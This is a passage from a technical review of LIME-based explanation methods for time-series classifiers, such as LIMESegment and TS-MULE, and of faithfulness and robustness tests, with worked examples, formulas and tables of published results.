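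For the weights, LEFTIST uses standard LIME's method, according to Tran and colleagues. It can also use Kernel SHAP, a relative of LIME that runs the same kind of regression with weights from game theory. A mask that keeps $|z|$ of the $d$ segments gets the weight

$$\pi(z) = \frac{d - 1}{\binom{d}{|z|}\,|z|\,(d - |z|)}.$$

The formula gives infinite weight to the full series and the empty one, which in practice forces the surrogate to match the classifier exactly on both. The coefficients are then the Shapley values. In the three-segment example they are 0.1083, 0.5833 and 0.0583, which add up to exactly 0.75 before rounding. The regressions in LIME and Kernel SHAP therefore differ less than is usually assumed, at least when the classifier is nearly additive.

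### Heartbeats in windows of 24 readings

In 2021 Neves and colleagues adapted LIME to the MIT-BIH arrhythmia database, which contains half-hour recordings from 47 people. They classified single heartbeats as normal or abnormal in one task and into four types in another. They cut each beat into nine fixed windows of 24 readings and generated 1,000 masked copies. Nine windows allow only 512 different masks, so many of the copies must have been repeats. Shorter windows would locate the evidence more precisely but require more copies, while longer ones would combine parts of the heartbeat that a doctor wants to keep apart.

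They tried three replacements for a window. The first sets it to zero, and the second sets it to the average level of that window in the training data. The third, which they call random, adds noise to the existing readings. This doesn't really remove the window, since its shape can remain visible under the noise.

The weights follow LIME's usual formula, but the surrogate is a Lasso regression instead of ridge. Lasso penalises the sum of the scores' absolute values, $\lambda \sum_k |\beta_k|$, and can set small scores to exactly zero, whereas ridge only shrinks them. In the three-segment example with equal weights, a Lasso penalty with $\lambda = 0.3$ lowers every score by 0.075, but not below zero, which gives 0.0375 for A, 0.5125 for B and zero for C. The explanation is shorter, but a zero means only that the segment's effect was small compared with the penalty.

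Neves and colleagues checked how well the surrogate reproduced two classifiers, a convolutional network and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a heartbeat according to the most similar ones in the training data. On the normal-or-abnormal task, with the average as the replacement, the surrogate's classes matched the network's with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 98.9 out of 100, but the mean R² was only 0.59. The surrogate nearly always chose the same class as the network but followed the changes in probability only loosely, and the segment scores are supposed to describe those changes. For the nearest-neighbour classifier, R² was about 0.6 with either constant replacement and 0.27 with noise, probably because fresh noise in every copy changes the output in ways that no function of the masks can predict. Neves and colleagues consider the approximation adequate,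 which seems fair for the classes but optimistic for the scores.

They also replaced the highest-scoring window with zeros and measured how much worse the classifier became. On the normal-or-abnormal task, the network's F1 score fell by 37.9 points with LIME's window and by 12.7 with a random one. A simpler method, which uses no surrogate model, swaps each window for readings from heartbeats of the other class and averages the fall in probability. Replacing its highest-ranked window with zeros lowered the network's score by 61.0 points. On the four-type task the two methods were nearly level, at 32.3 and 33.0. LIME clearly found windows that mattered to the classifier, but these results give little reason to prefer its regression to the simpler method.

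Reversing the readings inside the top window barely affected either classifier on the normal-or-abnormal task, which suggested that the explanations ignored order. In the paper's most original step, Neves and colleagues therefore trained new classifiers on each heartbeat together with its derivative (the change from one reading to the next). Reversing LIME's top window then lowered the nearest-neighbour classifier's F1 by 31.8 points, compared with 3.8 for a random window, but still had no such effect on the network on this task. Adding the derivative also made both classifiers worse, and the network's F1 on normal-or-abnormal beats fell from 90.3 to 73.2. Explanations that respect order are less useful if the classifiers perform too poorly for anyone to deploy them.

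In a user study, three people with medical training classified 20 heartbeats, first without an explanation and then with one. The experienced cardiologist classified 70% correctly without explanations, then got one more wrong after an explanation misled him. A resident also got one more wrong with explanations. A recent graduate changed two answers, one of them to the correct diagnosis. Three participants are too few to establish whether such explanations help, but the study showed no sign of a large benefit.

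### TS-MULE

*TS-MULE* (Schlegel, Vo and colleagues, 2021) tried to avoid cutting through the middle of a pattern by basing the cuts on the series itself. The method is for forecasting, so the surrogate predicts a value, such as the next hour's traffic, instead of a class probability, and each segment's score is in the units of the forecast. The rest of the procedure, including the local weighting, is the same as LIME's. The method offers several ways to replace the values in a removed segment, and the published results are for replacing them with zeros.

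Two of the methods for cutting a series into segments use the matrix profile, which records the distance from each stretch of $m$ consecutive readings to the most similar stretch elsewhere in the series, after both are z-normalised. A low value means that the pattern recurs, and a high value means that it is unusual. A series of 96 readings with $m = 10$ has 87 such values. The slope method places boundaries at the $k$ points where the profile changes most steeply, so a cut falls where the series passes from a recurring pattern to an unusual one, or back. The bin method divides the range of the profile into $k$ levels and groups neighbouring stretches with similar levels. A reading can belong to several overlapping stretches with different levels, so one variant assigns it to the lowest level and the other to the highest.

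A third method uses SAX, which turns a series into letters according to the height of each reading. With three height bands, nine readings might become *aaabbaccc*. Each run of the same letter is a segment, so this series has the four segments *aaa*, *bb*, *a* and *ccc*. If that is too few, the algorithm adds bands one at a time until the number of segments is within 10% of what the user asked for. SAX cuts are easy to understand, but a noisy series that hovers around the border between two bands will break into many tiny segments.

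Another method, the exponential cut, makes each segment about 2.7 times as long as the one before. Schlegel and colleagues say this gives more weight to recent readings, which usually matter most in a forecast. But because the most recent segments are the longest, the explanation is least precise about those readings.

They tested the cuts on two air-quality datasets and one traffic dataset with three types of network. For each combination, they replaced the highest-scoring readings, measured how much the forecast error changed, and divided by the change from replacing random readings. A ratio above 1 is better than random. In their preliminary results, equal windows did well on inputs of 24 time steps, and the slope method did better on inputs of 72. On the traffic data, slope cuts reached 9.29 with a recurrent network but 0.18 with a plain feed-forward network, whose forecasts were much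 poorer. The individual numbers are hard to interpret because the measure takes absolute values, so a replacement that improved the forecast would also count in the explanation's favour.

### LIMESegment

*LIMESegment* (Sivill and Flach, 2022) changed three parts of the method that earlier versions had mostly taken from LIME or set by hand. It uses separate algorithms to divide a series into meaningful units, alter it realistically, and measure how close two series are.

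The cutting algorithm, NNSegment, starts from short overlapping windows. Slides from a lecture at the University of Würzburg give the details. The algorithm first computes the correlation between every pair of windows:

$$\psi(A, B) = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(A, B)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(A)\operatorname{Var}(B)}}.$$

The correlation between two windows is 1 when they have the same shape, even if one is taller or sits higher than the other. The method then links each window to its nearest neighbour, the window it correlates with most strongly. If that neighbour is the next window along, the two join the same group. For example, if the first window's nearest neighbour is the second and the second's is the third, but the third's is not the fourth, the first three form a group and the fourth starts a new one. Successive windows share all but one of their readings, so the nearest neighbour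 will often be the next window. When it isn't, this suggests that the series has started to behave differently.

This usually leaves too many groups. The algorithm reduces them by comparing signal-to-noise ratios, where $\mu$ is a window's mean and $\sigma$ is now its standard deviation:

$$\rho(w_i, w_j) = \left| \frac{\mu(w_i)}{\sigma(w_i)} - \frac{\mu(w_j)}{\sigma(w_j)} \right|.$$

Each window joins the neighboring stretch with the more similar ratio. If a window has a ratio of 6 and the stretches to its left and right have ratios of 5 and 50, it joins the left. Merging stops when the number of segments reaches the user's target. The ratio reflects differences in level and noisiness that correlation ignores. However, adding a constant to the whole series changes every ratio, so the cuts can depend on how the data is scaled. A flat window, such as one recorded while an appliance is off,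 has a standard deviation of zero and needs special treatment.

The second algorithm produces the replacement. It treats a series as events on top of a background, so removing an event should leave the background behind. A short-time Fourier transform splits the series into short stretches and measures how strong each frequency is in each one. According to Richards (2023), *Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks for Pre-Symptomatic Pathogen Exposure Detection*, an undergraduate project report, LIMESegment then takes as the background the frequency band that is strongest overall and varies least over time. The inverse transform turns that band back into a signal, and the matching piece of that signal fills each missing segment in the masked copy.

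This should produce fewer strange inputs than a block of zeros, as long as the series has a steady background and the classifier isn't using it. Suppose a classifier recognises a faulty motor by a constant hum. If the hum is the background, every masked copy still contains it, so the probability never falls and all the segments score close to zero.

Richards tried the replacement on five channels of smartwatch data and judged the results by eye. They looked nearly realistic for a stress score and reasonable for heart rate. For step counts, the replacement showed people taking steps while they slept. It produced rapid spikes in the watch's estimate of the wearer's energy level, which normally changes smoothly. It did worst on a channel that records only whether someone is asleep or awake. These are one student's impressions, but the failures follow from the method, because a single frequency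 band can't imitate a count or an on-off signal.

Richards also suggests training a classifier to tell original series from altered ones and preferring the replacement that makes this hardest, which is a better test than inspecting the series by eye.

The third algorithm is dynamic time warping, which supplies the distance $D$ for the weights. It compares two series after stretching them in time so that similar parts line up:

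$$\mathrm{DTW}(x, x')^2 = \min_{\pi} \sum_{(i, j) \in \pi} d(x_i, x'_j).$$

Here $d$ measures the difference between two readings, for instance as their squared difference, and the path $\pi$ is a list of matched pairs. The path must begin with the two first readings, end with the two last, and never go backwards in either series. The series (0, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0) contain the same bump one step apart. Comparing them position by position gives a squared distance of 2, while dynamic time warping matches the bumps and gives zero.

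It isn't obvious why LIME needs dynamic time warping, since a masked copy keeps its surviving readings in their original places and there should be little misalignment to correct. The more important change may be that the distance now depends on the readings as well as the mask, so removing the main spike moves a copy further from the original than removing a flat stretch does. A position-by-position measure such as Euclidean distance would also achieve that. However, Richards reports that Sivill and Flach got more stable explanations with dynamic time warping than with Euclidean distance. They used a fast approximation whose running time grows in proportion to the length of the series, rather than with the square of the length as in the exact version.

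The last step is a ridge regression, as in standard LIME. The user sets the number of segments, and Tran and colleagues point out that LIMESegment always used three. With three segments and a fixed background for each series, there are only eight distinct masked copies, however many the software draws. Eight outputs are enough to find the regression's four coefficients, as the worked example shows, although Tran and colleagues regard them as too little data. But LIMESegment can't average over different replacements, as LEFTIST does by borrowing stretches from many series. If the one background signal pushes the classifier towards a class, drawing more copies won't reveal it.

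Sivill and Flach reported in 2022 that LIMESegment outperformed existing adaptations of LIME on various classification tasks. According to Richards, their tests also favoured the background replacement over noise and constants. They acknowledged that the results depend on choosing a suitable window size and number of segments, and all the series they tested were fairly short, with a single channel and no missing values. In 2024, *Time is Not Enough* still treated LIMESegment as the state of the art among methods that explain series in the time domain. It found that most methods did better when they removed a frequency within a stretch of time instead of the whole stretch. But its robustness test added noise to the raw series for one kind of explanation and to the frequency strengths for the other, so that part of the comparison did not test the two kinds under quite the same conditions.

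LIMESegment can fail badly outside those conditions, as Richards found when he extended the code to several channels and applied it to three networks that detect COVID infections from a week of smartwatch data. He added noise with a standard deviation of 0.000001 to each series and checked whether the explanation stayed the same. It stayed the same in 0% of cases in every trial he reports. Replacing the segment ranked most important barely lowered the networks' confidence and sometimes raised it. Noise that small is unlikely to have caused the explanations to change. The random masks may have differed between the two runs, or the extension to several channels may have had a fault. Either way, 1,000 masked copies per series were not enough to make these explanations repeatable.

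## What faithfulness and robustness tests measure

Papers that propose a new explanation method usually claim that it beats its rivals on two scores, one for faithfulness and one for robustness. Tran and colleagues, for example, took both measures from LIMESegment and followed its set-up. To compute each score, researchers alter the series, rerun the classifier or the explanation method, and average the change. Neither score reliably separates good explanations from poor ones.

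### Altering the top segment

The simplest faithfulness test alters the segment with the highest score and records how far the probability falls. Averaged over a test set $X$, the result is

$$F = \frac{1}{|X|} \sum_{x \in X} \big[ f_c(x) - f_c(\tilde{x}) \big],$$

where $\tilde{x}$ is the series with its top segment altered and $f_c$ is the probability of class $c$. This is LIMESegment's test. Tran and colleagues describe the alteration as reversing the segment in time, so that its last reading comes first. Other researchers replace the segment's values instead.

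In the three-segment example, LIME ranks B first. Replacing B lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.30, so the explanation scores 0.60. Ranking A first would score 0.10, and ranking C first would score 0.05. Picking a segment at random would score 0.25 on average, and readers need this baseline to see that a reported 0.25 is no better than chance.

Reversing B instead can give a very different result. If the classifier's output on the reversed version were 0.75, the same explanation would score 0.15.

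Reversing a segment has an advantage over replacing it with zeros because it preserves the segment's mean and spread. But a symmetric segment hardly changes when it is reversed. The readings (0, 1, 2, 1, 0) are the same in both directions, and the main spike of a heartbeat can be nearly symmetric. A classifier could depend entirely on that spike and the test would still show almost no effect. Reversal tests whether the order of the readings within a segment matters, which is a narrower question than whether the segment matters. It can also create a jump at each end of the segment, and the classifier may react to the jumps. For example, a segment that climbs from 0 to 2 starts at 2 and ends at 0 after reversal.

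Removing a longer segment also tends to lower the probability more. Suppose another method merges A and B into one segment. Removing it leaves only C, the probability drops to 0.20, and the score rises from 0.60 to 0.70. A method that treats the whole heartbeat as a single segment scores 0.75, the highest of all, although its explanation contains no information. A test can therefore fairly compare a method that produces three segments with one that produces ten only if it alters the same number of readings for both.

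Tran and colleagues' own results need particular care because their method builds segments by merging neighbours and accepts a merge only if this same faithfulness score does not fall. A high final score is therefore partly a result of selecting for it. They also measure the fall in the probability of the true class. If the classifier has got a heartbeat wrong, removing the segment responsible for the mistake should raise that probability, so a correct explanation of the mistake would lower the average fall. Measuring the fall in the predicted class's probability avoids this problem.

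Duplicated evidence causes the opposite problem, a low score for a reasonable explanation. In the example where either A or B is enough for the classifier, LIME with equal weights gives A and B 0.40 each and C zero. Removing A leaves B, so the probability stays at 0.90 and the explanation scores zero, the same score it would get for ranking C first.

### Comparing the scores with the falls

Looking only at the top segment wastes the other scores. A second test removes each segment $k$ in turn, records the fall $\Delta_k = f(x) - f(x \text{ without } k)$, and computes the correlation between the falls and the scores $\beta_k$:

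$$r = \frac{\sum_k (\beta_k - \bar{\beta})(\Delta_k - \bar{\Delta})}{\sqrt{\sum_k (\beta_k - \bar{\beta})^2 \, \sum_k (\Delta_k - \bar{\Delta})^2}}.$$

The bars denote averages over the segments. A correlation of 1 means that the scores rise and fall exactly in line with the effects of removal.

In the three-segment example, the scores are 0.1125, 0.5875 and 0.0625 and the falls are 0.10, 0.60 and 0.05, which gives a correlation above 0.9999. Swapping the scores of A and C, so that the explanation ranks them in the wrong order, lowers the correlation only to 0.986. When one of three segments dominates, almost any explanation that ranks it first gets a correlation near 1. In the example with duplicated evidence, every fall is zero, so the correlation is undefined.

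Correlation also ignores the size of the scores. Multiplying them all by ten leaves $r$ unchanged, so a high correlation doesn't entitle anyone to read a score of 0.05 as five percentage points. Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification*, test that reading for attribution maps. They remove the highest-scoring readings and compute the share of the map's positive total that those readings held:

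$$\text{share removed} = \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{removed}} r_i}{\sum_{i:\, r_i > 0} r_i}.$$

They then plot an adjusted measure of the fall in output against this share. For a well-calibrated map, the plot should be a straight line, and readings that hold 30% of the score should account for 30% of the fall.

None of the six methods Turbé and colleagues tried followed the line. They conclude that the scores work more like a ranking. A reading with a score of 0.10 matters more than one with 0.05, but it may not account for 10% of the prediction. They judged the curves by eye, and duplicated evidence would bend a curve away from the line even for a sensible map, because removing the first of two duplicates doesn't change the prediction. Still, the result is a reason not to read too much into the exact numbers on a heatmap.

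### Removing more and more of the series

Removing several segments one after another gets round the problem of duplicates, because sooner or later both copies are gone. The test produces a curve of the output against the share of the series removed. Baer and colleagues use two such curves, one that removes the most important parts first and one that removes the least important first. The degradation score is the average gap between them over $m$ steps:

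$$\mathrm{DS} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \big( q_i^{\text{least first}} - q_i^{\text{most first}} \big),$$

where $q_i$ is the class probability after step $i$. For LIME's explanation of the three-segment heartbeat, the steps are:

| Step | Most important first | Least important first | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 (B removed) | 0.85 (C removed) | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.20 (B and A removed) | 0.70 (C and A removed) | 0.50 |
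| 3 | 0.15 (all removed) | 0.15 (all removed) | 0.00 |

The degradation score is $(0.55 + 0.50 + 0)/3 = 0.35$. Reversing the ranking would give −0.35, and an uninformative ranking should average zero. The score can't reach 1 here because both curves end at the same point. Baer and colleagues stop after removing half the series.

Subtracting one curve from the other partly corrects for the out-of-distribution problem. A classifier may become less confident about any damaged series, whichever readings are overwritten. If the damage alone lowers confidence by 0.20 on both curves, the subtraction cancels it out. But the effect is not always equal. Overwriting scattered readings creates a row of isolated spikes, while overwriting a continuous stretch creates one flat gap, and one of these may be much less like the classifier's training data than the other.

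Turbé and colleagues try to prevent the problem during training. In each batch of training series, they replace a random share of the readings, from none to 80%, with random numbers from a standard normal distribution, in blocks of one to seven consecutive time steps. The test later replaces the important readings with the same kind of noise. Because the network was trained on many series altered this way, a fall in its output should mean that it has lost information it was using.

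An older remedy, ROAR, removes the top-ranked parts from both the training and test data and trains a new model on what is left. Turbé and colleagues object that the new model may rely on different readings, so its accuracy reflects the dataset more than the model being explained.

They measure the fall relative to the original output,

$$\tilde{S} = \frac{f(x) - f(\bar{x})}{f(x)},$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the damaged series, and take the area under the curve of $\tilde{S}$ as the most important readings disappear. A larger area is better. (A companion score also rewards a small fall when the least important readings go. They call it a modified F1 score, but their formula lacks the usual factor of 2, so a perfect method would get 0.5.)

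Turbé and colleagues applied this to three types of network on three datasets: one synthetic, one of ECGs, and FordA from the UCR archive. A sampling estimate of Shapley values had the largest area in eight of the nine combinations. Kernel SHAP, whose regression resembles LIME's, had an area within 0.05 of a random ranking's in all nine and below it in four. The regression had to score every reading separately, which meant estimating 3,000 scores from random masks for a synthetic series with six channels of 500 time steps. Its failure supports using fewer units and doesn't suggest that the same regression would fail on ten segments.

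InterpretTime, the library by Turbé and colleagues, suits attribution maps better than segment explanations. Cutting an ECG200 heartbeat into four equal segments gives 24 readings per segment, but the network trained on solid blocks of at most seven noisy readings. Testing segment explanations would require training with longer blocks. The method also requires control of the training, so a hospital that has bought a finished classifier can't use it. Training a second copy of the classifier with noise for the test would invite the objection that Turbé and colleagues make to ROAR.

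### Tests that work for only one class

Even when a classifier has seen similar perturbed series before, it still assigns a class to every series, including one made up entirely of replacement values. The choice of replacement values can therefore determine which explanations score well.

The three-segment example shows why. With all three segments replaced, the classifier gives a probability of 0.15 for ischaemic and therefore 0.85 for normal. For an ischaemic heartbeat that starts at 0.90, the probability of ischaemic falls by 0.75. If the same replacement values go into a normal heartbeat that the classifier calls normal with a probability of 0.90, the probability of normal falls by only 0.05. Some partial replacements might cause a larger fall, but a correct explanation of a normal heartbeat generally has little room to score well on this test.

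Baer and colleagues looked for this effect in four of the larger UCR datasets. FordA, FordB and Wafer have two classes each, and ElectricDevices has seven. They trained two convolutional networks, ResNet and InceptionTime, on each dataset and computed five kinds of attribution map for 300 test series per class. For each map, they replaced readings in steps of 2% of the series. They tried six kinds of replacement, including zeros, noise and a local average, as well as a range of constants from −2 to 2.

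To measure the difference between classes, they subtract a penalty from the average degradation score:

$$\mathrm{DS}_c = \overline{\mathrm{DS}} - \alpha \Delta, \qquad \Delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big|\overline{\mathrm{DS}}_1 - \overline{\mathrm{DS}}_0\big|.$$

With more than two classes, $\Delta$ averages this difference over all pairs. They set $\alpha = 1$. With two classes of equal size, the adjusted score is then the average minus half the difference, which equals the lower of the two class scores.

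The results below are for InceptionTime. The maps were made by occlusion, which removes parts of the series and records how the classifier's output changes. The test used zeros as the replacement values.

| Dataset | Average degradation score | Class-adjusted score |
|---|---|---|
| FordA | 0.205 | −0.001 |
| FordB | 0.103 | 0.015 |
| Wafer | 0.278 | 0.016 |
| ElectricDevices | 0.269 | 0.162 |

On FordA, the average score is 0.205 and the worse class scores about zero, so the other class scores about 0.41. The test found strong evidence of faithfulness for one class and none for the other. The results for FordB and Wafer are almost as uneven. ElectricDevices looks better, though Baer and colleagues caution that averaging over pairs of its seven classes may hide some of the effect.

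Scores also vary with the replacement values, which makes it doubtful that the maps are good for one class and bad for the other. On Wafer, the same occlusion maps for the same InceptionTime network scored 0.278 with zeros, which suggests they are useful, and −0.204 with random noise, which suggests they are worse than useless. Among the constants, values around 0.5 often gave the best adjusted scores on the two Ford datasets, while negative constants mostly gave negative scores. This fits Baer and colleagues' suspicion that the networks link certain values to certain classes, though they did not test it directly.

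Schlegel and Keim had similar trouble in earlier work, when they compared 16 kinds of replacement. In most datasets, no more than 60% of the series changed class, whichever kind they used. A class-dependent effect could explain this, because a series would be unlikely to change class if the replacement resembled the class it already had.

Occlusion often scored slightly higher than integrated gradients in these experiments, while plain gradients frequently scored zero or below. Occlusion may have had an advantage because it finds important readings by removing them, as the test does. LIME has the same advantage whenever a test removes segments the way LIME did. A more demanding test would replace the removed readings differently from the explanation method and report the result for each class.

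### Planting the answer

Synthetic data offers a way to avoid removal altogether. Researchers plant a signal at a known place in each series, train a classifier to recognise it, and check whether the explanation marks that place. Baer and colleagues build each series as

$$x = n + s,$$

where $n$ is background noise and $s$ is the planted signal, which is zero outside a window. They go through the readings from the highest score to the lowest and compute precision and recall at each point. The area under the resulting curve, AUC-PR, is 1 for a map that ranks every reading in the window above every reading outside it. A random map gets about $p$, the share of the series that the window covers, so they rescale:

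$$\text{AUC-PR}' = \frac{\text{AUC-PR} - p}{1 - p}.$$

An area of 0.60 becomes 0.50 if the window covers 20% of the series, but only 0.33 if it covers 40%, because a random map would then get 0.40.

*xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026) describes a Python package that generates such series and records where the signal is. The package also includes simpler measures, such as the share of the total score that falls inside the window and the "pointing game", which checks only whether the highest score does. The choice of measure matters for segment-based methods. If the window is 30 readings long and the method has cut the series into segments of 50, even the right segment has a precision of at most 0.60. In the pointing game, all 50 readings tie for the highest score, and which one the software picks is a matter of chance. If it picks one of the 30 inside the window, the explanation passes with no penalty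 for the extra 20.

The planted window shows where the researchers put the signal, which may not be the part of the series the classifier uses. Turbé and colleagues point out that a network may need only part of the signal in the benchmark by Ismail and colleagues. A faithful map would then leave some of the window blank and score lower as a result. Turbé and colleagues' own synthetic dataset makes it harder for a network to rely on only part of the signal, because the class depends on whether the frequencies of two separate waves add up to more than a threshold. The network has to use both waves, but it could still work out each frequency from a few cycles.

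A network may also use something outside the window. Baer warns that generating the data can introduce unintended differences between the classes, which a network may learn as a shortcut. A good shortcut gives high accuracy too, even though high accuracy is usually taken as a sign that the network found the planted signal.

In *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025), Baer, Grau and colleagues ran the planted-signal test and the removal test on the same maps. They made eight two-class datasets, each with 1,000 training series of 150 readings. The signal was a raised level, a smooth pulse, a sine wave or a rising trend, placed at a random position. In four datasets the classes differed only in the height of the signal (1 or 2), and in the other four only in its length (30 or 60 readings). Class 1 always had the higher or longer signal.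 They explained the predictions of ResNet and InceptionTime with plain gradients, integrated gradients and occlusion. Both models were at least 90% accurate on every dataset, except that InceptionTime was 72% accurate on pulses of different heights.

The two tests gave opposite results in most datasets about which class had the better maps. Maps for class 1 scored better on the planted-window test in seven of the eight datasets, and in two of those their score was more than double that for class 0. Maps for class 0 scored better on the removal test in six of the eight. For individual series, a map's score on one test poorly predicted its score on the other, with rank correlations ranging from −0.18 to 0.291 depending on the dataset and class.

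These datasets are about as simple as possible, so the disagreement is worrying, but it doesn't show which test is wrong. The result of removing readings depends on what replaces them. Baer and colleagues also removed exactly as many readings as the signal contained, which in the length datasets means 30 for one class and 60 for the other.

The planted windows may be a poor reference for scoring the maps in at least one dataset, the one with raised levels of different lengths, where the maps for class 1 scored close to random. Baer and colleagues think the methods marked the edges of the raised stretch and ignored its middle. Another possible reason is that they standardised each series after planting the signal. If a raised level of height 2 covers 30 of the 150 readings, standardising moves the background to an average of about −0.31. If it covers 60, the background moves to about −0.57.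 The readings outside the window therefore carry information about the class, and a faithful map of a network that used them would score badly. These averages are calculated from the study's design, and it is unknown whether the networks used the background.

Both studies tested only attribution maps. Baer and colleagues suggest testing LIMESegment in the same way. Segment explanations also depend on replacements, and the probabilities in two-class problems still add up to one, so there is little reason to expect these explanations to avoid the same problems.

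### Robustness to small changes

Robustness tests leave the classifier's reasoning aside and ask whether the explanation survives a little noise. The simplest version adds random noise $\varepsilon$ to the series $M$ times and counts how often the top segment stays the same:

$$R = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{top}(x + \varepsilon_m) = \text{top}(x)\big].$$

The bracket equals 1 when the top segment is unchanged and 0 otherwise. The noise must be small enough for the prediction to stay almost the same. If the prediction changes, the basis for it may have changed too, and a faithful explanation should reflect that.

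Methods that choose their own cuts complicate the count, because noise can move a boundary. If the top segment runs from reading 37 to 60 before the noise and from 38 to 60 afterwards, most people would call it the same segment, even though the two don't match exactly. One solution is to divide the number of readings the two segments share by the number that belong to either, here 23/24, and treat them as the same segment if the result is above a chosen threshold. Two papers that use different thresholds can get different robustness scores for the same method.

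LIME's random masks can also change the explanation when no noise is added to the series. Running LIME twice on the unchanged series shows how much of the disagreement comes from sampling. Without this control, a low $R$ combines sensitivity to noise with variation between runs, as probably happened in Richards' smartwatch experiment.

Other measures use all the scores. Write $\phi(x)$ for the list of scores that explains $x$. Maximum sensitivity is the largest change in that list for any series $x'$ within a distance $\rho$ of the original, and average sensitivity is the mean change:

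$$\mathrm{Sens}_{\max} = \max_{\|x' - x\| \le \rho} \|\phi(x') - \phi(x)\|, \qquad \mathrm{Sens}_{\text{avg}} = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\,\|\phi(x') - \phi(x)\|.$$

Low values are good. The software cannot try every nearby series, so it takes the maximum over the copies it samples. Sampling more copies can raise this maximum but cannot lower it.

Suppose a heartbeat has the scores (0.11, 0.59, 0.06), and three noisy copies get (0.13, 0.57, 0.06), (0.10, 0.60, 0.06) and (0.35, 0.30, 0.06). The changes have lengths of 0.03, 0.01 and 0.38, so the average sensitivity is 0.14 and the maximum is 0.38. The top segment stays the same in two of the three copies. These measures can disagree when two segments are nearly tied, as A and B are for the classifier that needs only one of them. If their scores change from 0.41 and 0.39 to 0.39 and 0.41, the measured sensitivity is very small, but the change counts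 as a complete failure on the top-segment measure.

Sensitivity depends on the size of the scores. For instance, a ridge penalty can shrink every LIME score by a third. If it shrinks the scores for the noisy copies by the same proportion, sensitivity also falls by a third, even though the explanations are no more robust. Rescaling each list of scores to the same total size before comparing them removes this effect.

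A much bigger loophole is that a method can get perfect robustness scores by ignoring the series. If a method gives every heartbeat the scores (1, 0, 0), its top segment never changes, so $R$ is 100% and both sensitivities are zero, the best possible results. But in the three-segment example it would pick A and score 0.10 for faithfulness, well below the 0.25 of a random choice. A robustness score is therefore meaningful only alongside a faithfulness score for the same explanations.

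Turbé and colleagues recall a similar problem with some attribution methods for photographs, which appealed to human experts but turned out to produce maps that didn't depend on the model. *Don't Get Me Wrong: How to Apply Deep Visual Interpretations to Time Series* (2022) includes a sanity test that can catch this by comparing a map with those produced after disrupting the network layer by layer. A good map should change a great deal, but the constant explanation would not change at all.

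Even a method that picks segments blindly gets some credit for robustness. If it chooses one of three segments at random each time, its choices before and after the noise agree in one case out of three. With $k$ segments, they agree in $1/k$ of cases:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \frac{1}{k} \cdot \frac{1}{k} = \frac{1}{k}.$$

Tran and colleagues ran LIMESegment with three segments, so its score by chance would be 33%, compared with 10% for a method with ten segments. For $k$ segments, $(R - 1/k)/(1 - 1/k)$ corrects for this by measuring the share of the possible improvement over chance. An $R$ of 60% becomes 0.40 with three segments and 0.56 with ten, so the method with ten segments has done better although the raw scores are equal.

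Even after the correction, a method that tends to pick the same segment regardless of the series scores too high. If it picks the middle segment 80% of the time and each of the other two 10% of the time, two of its picks agree in $0.8^2 + 0.1^2 + 0.1^2 = 66\%$ of cases. A better baseline for such a method is the agreement between its explanations of two unrelated series from the same dataset, at least when both series are cut at the same points.

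Tran and colleagues' method starts with equal segments and merges them. As expected, when they increased the starting number of segments, its robustness usually fell and its faithfulness tended to rise. Finer segments can fit the evidence more closely, but they also create more ways for the top segment to change. Two methods that differ in how finely they cut a series may therefore simply be at different points on the same trade-off.

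## Where to cut the series and what to put in a removed segment

LIME-style methods need a rule for turning a mask into an altered series, which *Explaining the Predictions of Time Series Classifiers* (2020) calls a mapping function. For a time series, the rule makes assumptions about where the segments begin and end and about what the classifier receives in place of a missing one. Either assumption can be wrong while the other is fine. Badly placed boundaries split one piece of evidence across several segments or leave it as a small part of a long one, while a bad replacement adds a new pattern that the classifier may respond to.

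### Eight ways to cut a series

*An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues, 2025) compares eight ways of cutting a series, using five datasets and scoring the segments with Shapley values estimated by sampling.

| Dataset | What it records | Channels | Readings per channel | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GunPoint | Actors drawing a gun or pointing | 1 | 150 | 2 |
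| UWave | Acceleration of a hand making gestures | 3 | 315 | 8 |
| EOG | Electrical signals from eye movements | 2 | 1,250 | 12 |
| KeplerLightCurves | Brightness of stars | 1 | 4,767 | 7 |
| MilitaryPress | Body positions during a strength exercise | 8 | 161 | 4 |

The four classifiers were ResNet, a random forest, MiniRocket (many sliding filters followed by a linear model) and QUANT (quantiles of many intervals followed by decision trees).

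One of the eight methods makes all segments the same length, and another is NNSegment, the cutting algorithm from LIMESegment. The other six look for points where the series' behavior changes. ClaSP, for example, trains a small classifier at each possible boundary to tell the stretches on the left from those on the right, and cuts where the classifier separates them best.

Papadeas and colleagues judged the explanations with InterpretTime, the library by Turbé and colleagues, and a measure called AUC Difference. AUC Difference replaces the highest-scoring readings, 4% of the series at a time, with values from the average series of an "opposite" class, the one whose average series gets the lowest probability of belonging to the predicted class. If the explanation is good, the probability of the predicted class falls quickly. The test then starts from the opposite-class series and restores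 the original readings in the same order, which should make the probability rise quickly. The score is the area under the rising curve minus the area under the falling one, and a score near 1 is best.

For most pairs of dataset and classifier, the cutting method made little difference to any of these scores. Papadeas and colleagues recommend equal segments because they take almost no computation. They claim in their abstract that equal segments consistently outperform most of the alternatives, but scores this close support equal segments more for their speed than for their quality. They also claim that the number of segments matters more than the cutting method. That may well be true, but they report no experiment that varies the number.

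Part of the reason for the near-ties is that most of the algorithms produced segments of similar lengths. Papadeas and colleagues measured this with a normalised entropy, which for $d$ segments of lengths $l_1, \dots, l_d$ in a series of $N$ readings can be written as

$$H = -\frac{1}{\log d} \sum_{k=1}^{d} \frac{l_k}{N} \log \frac{l_k}{N}.$$

Four segments of 24 readings have an entropy of 1, while segments of 6, 6, 6 and 78 readings have an entropy of 0.50. But segments of equal length can mix different parts of a series. The lead-in, spike, after-spike stretch and tail in this report's first example have 20, 16, 24 and 36 readings, so their entropy is 0.97. Cutting the same heartbeat into four equal segments would put three quarters of the spike and half of the stretch after it into one segment.

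### Where the cuts and replacements did matter

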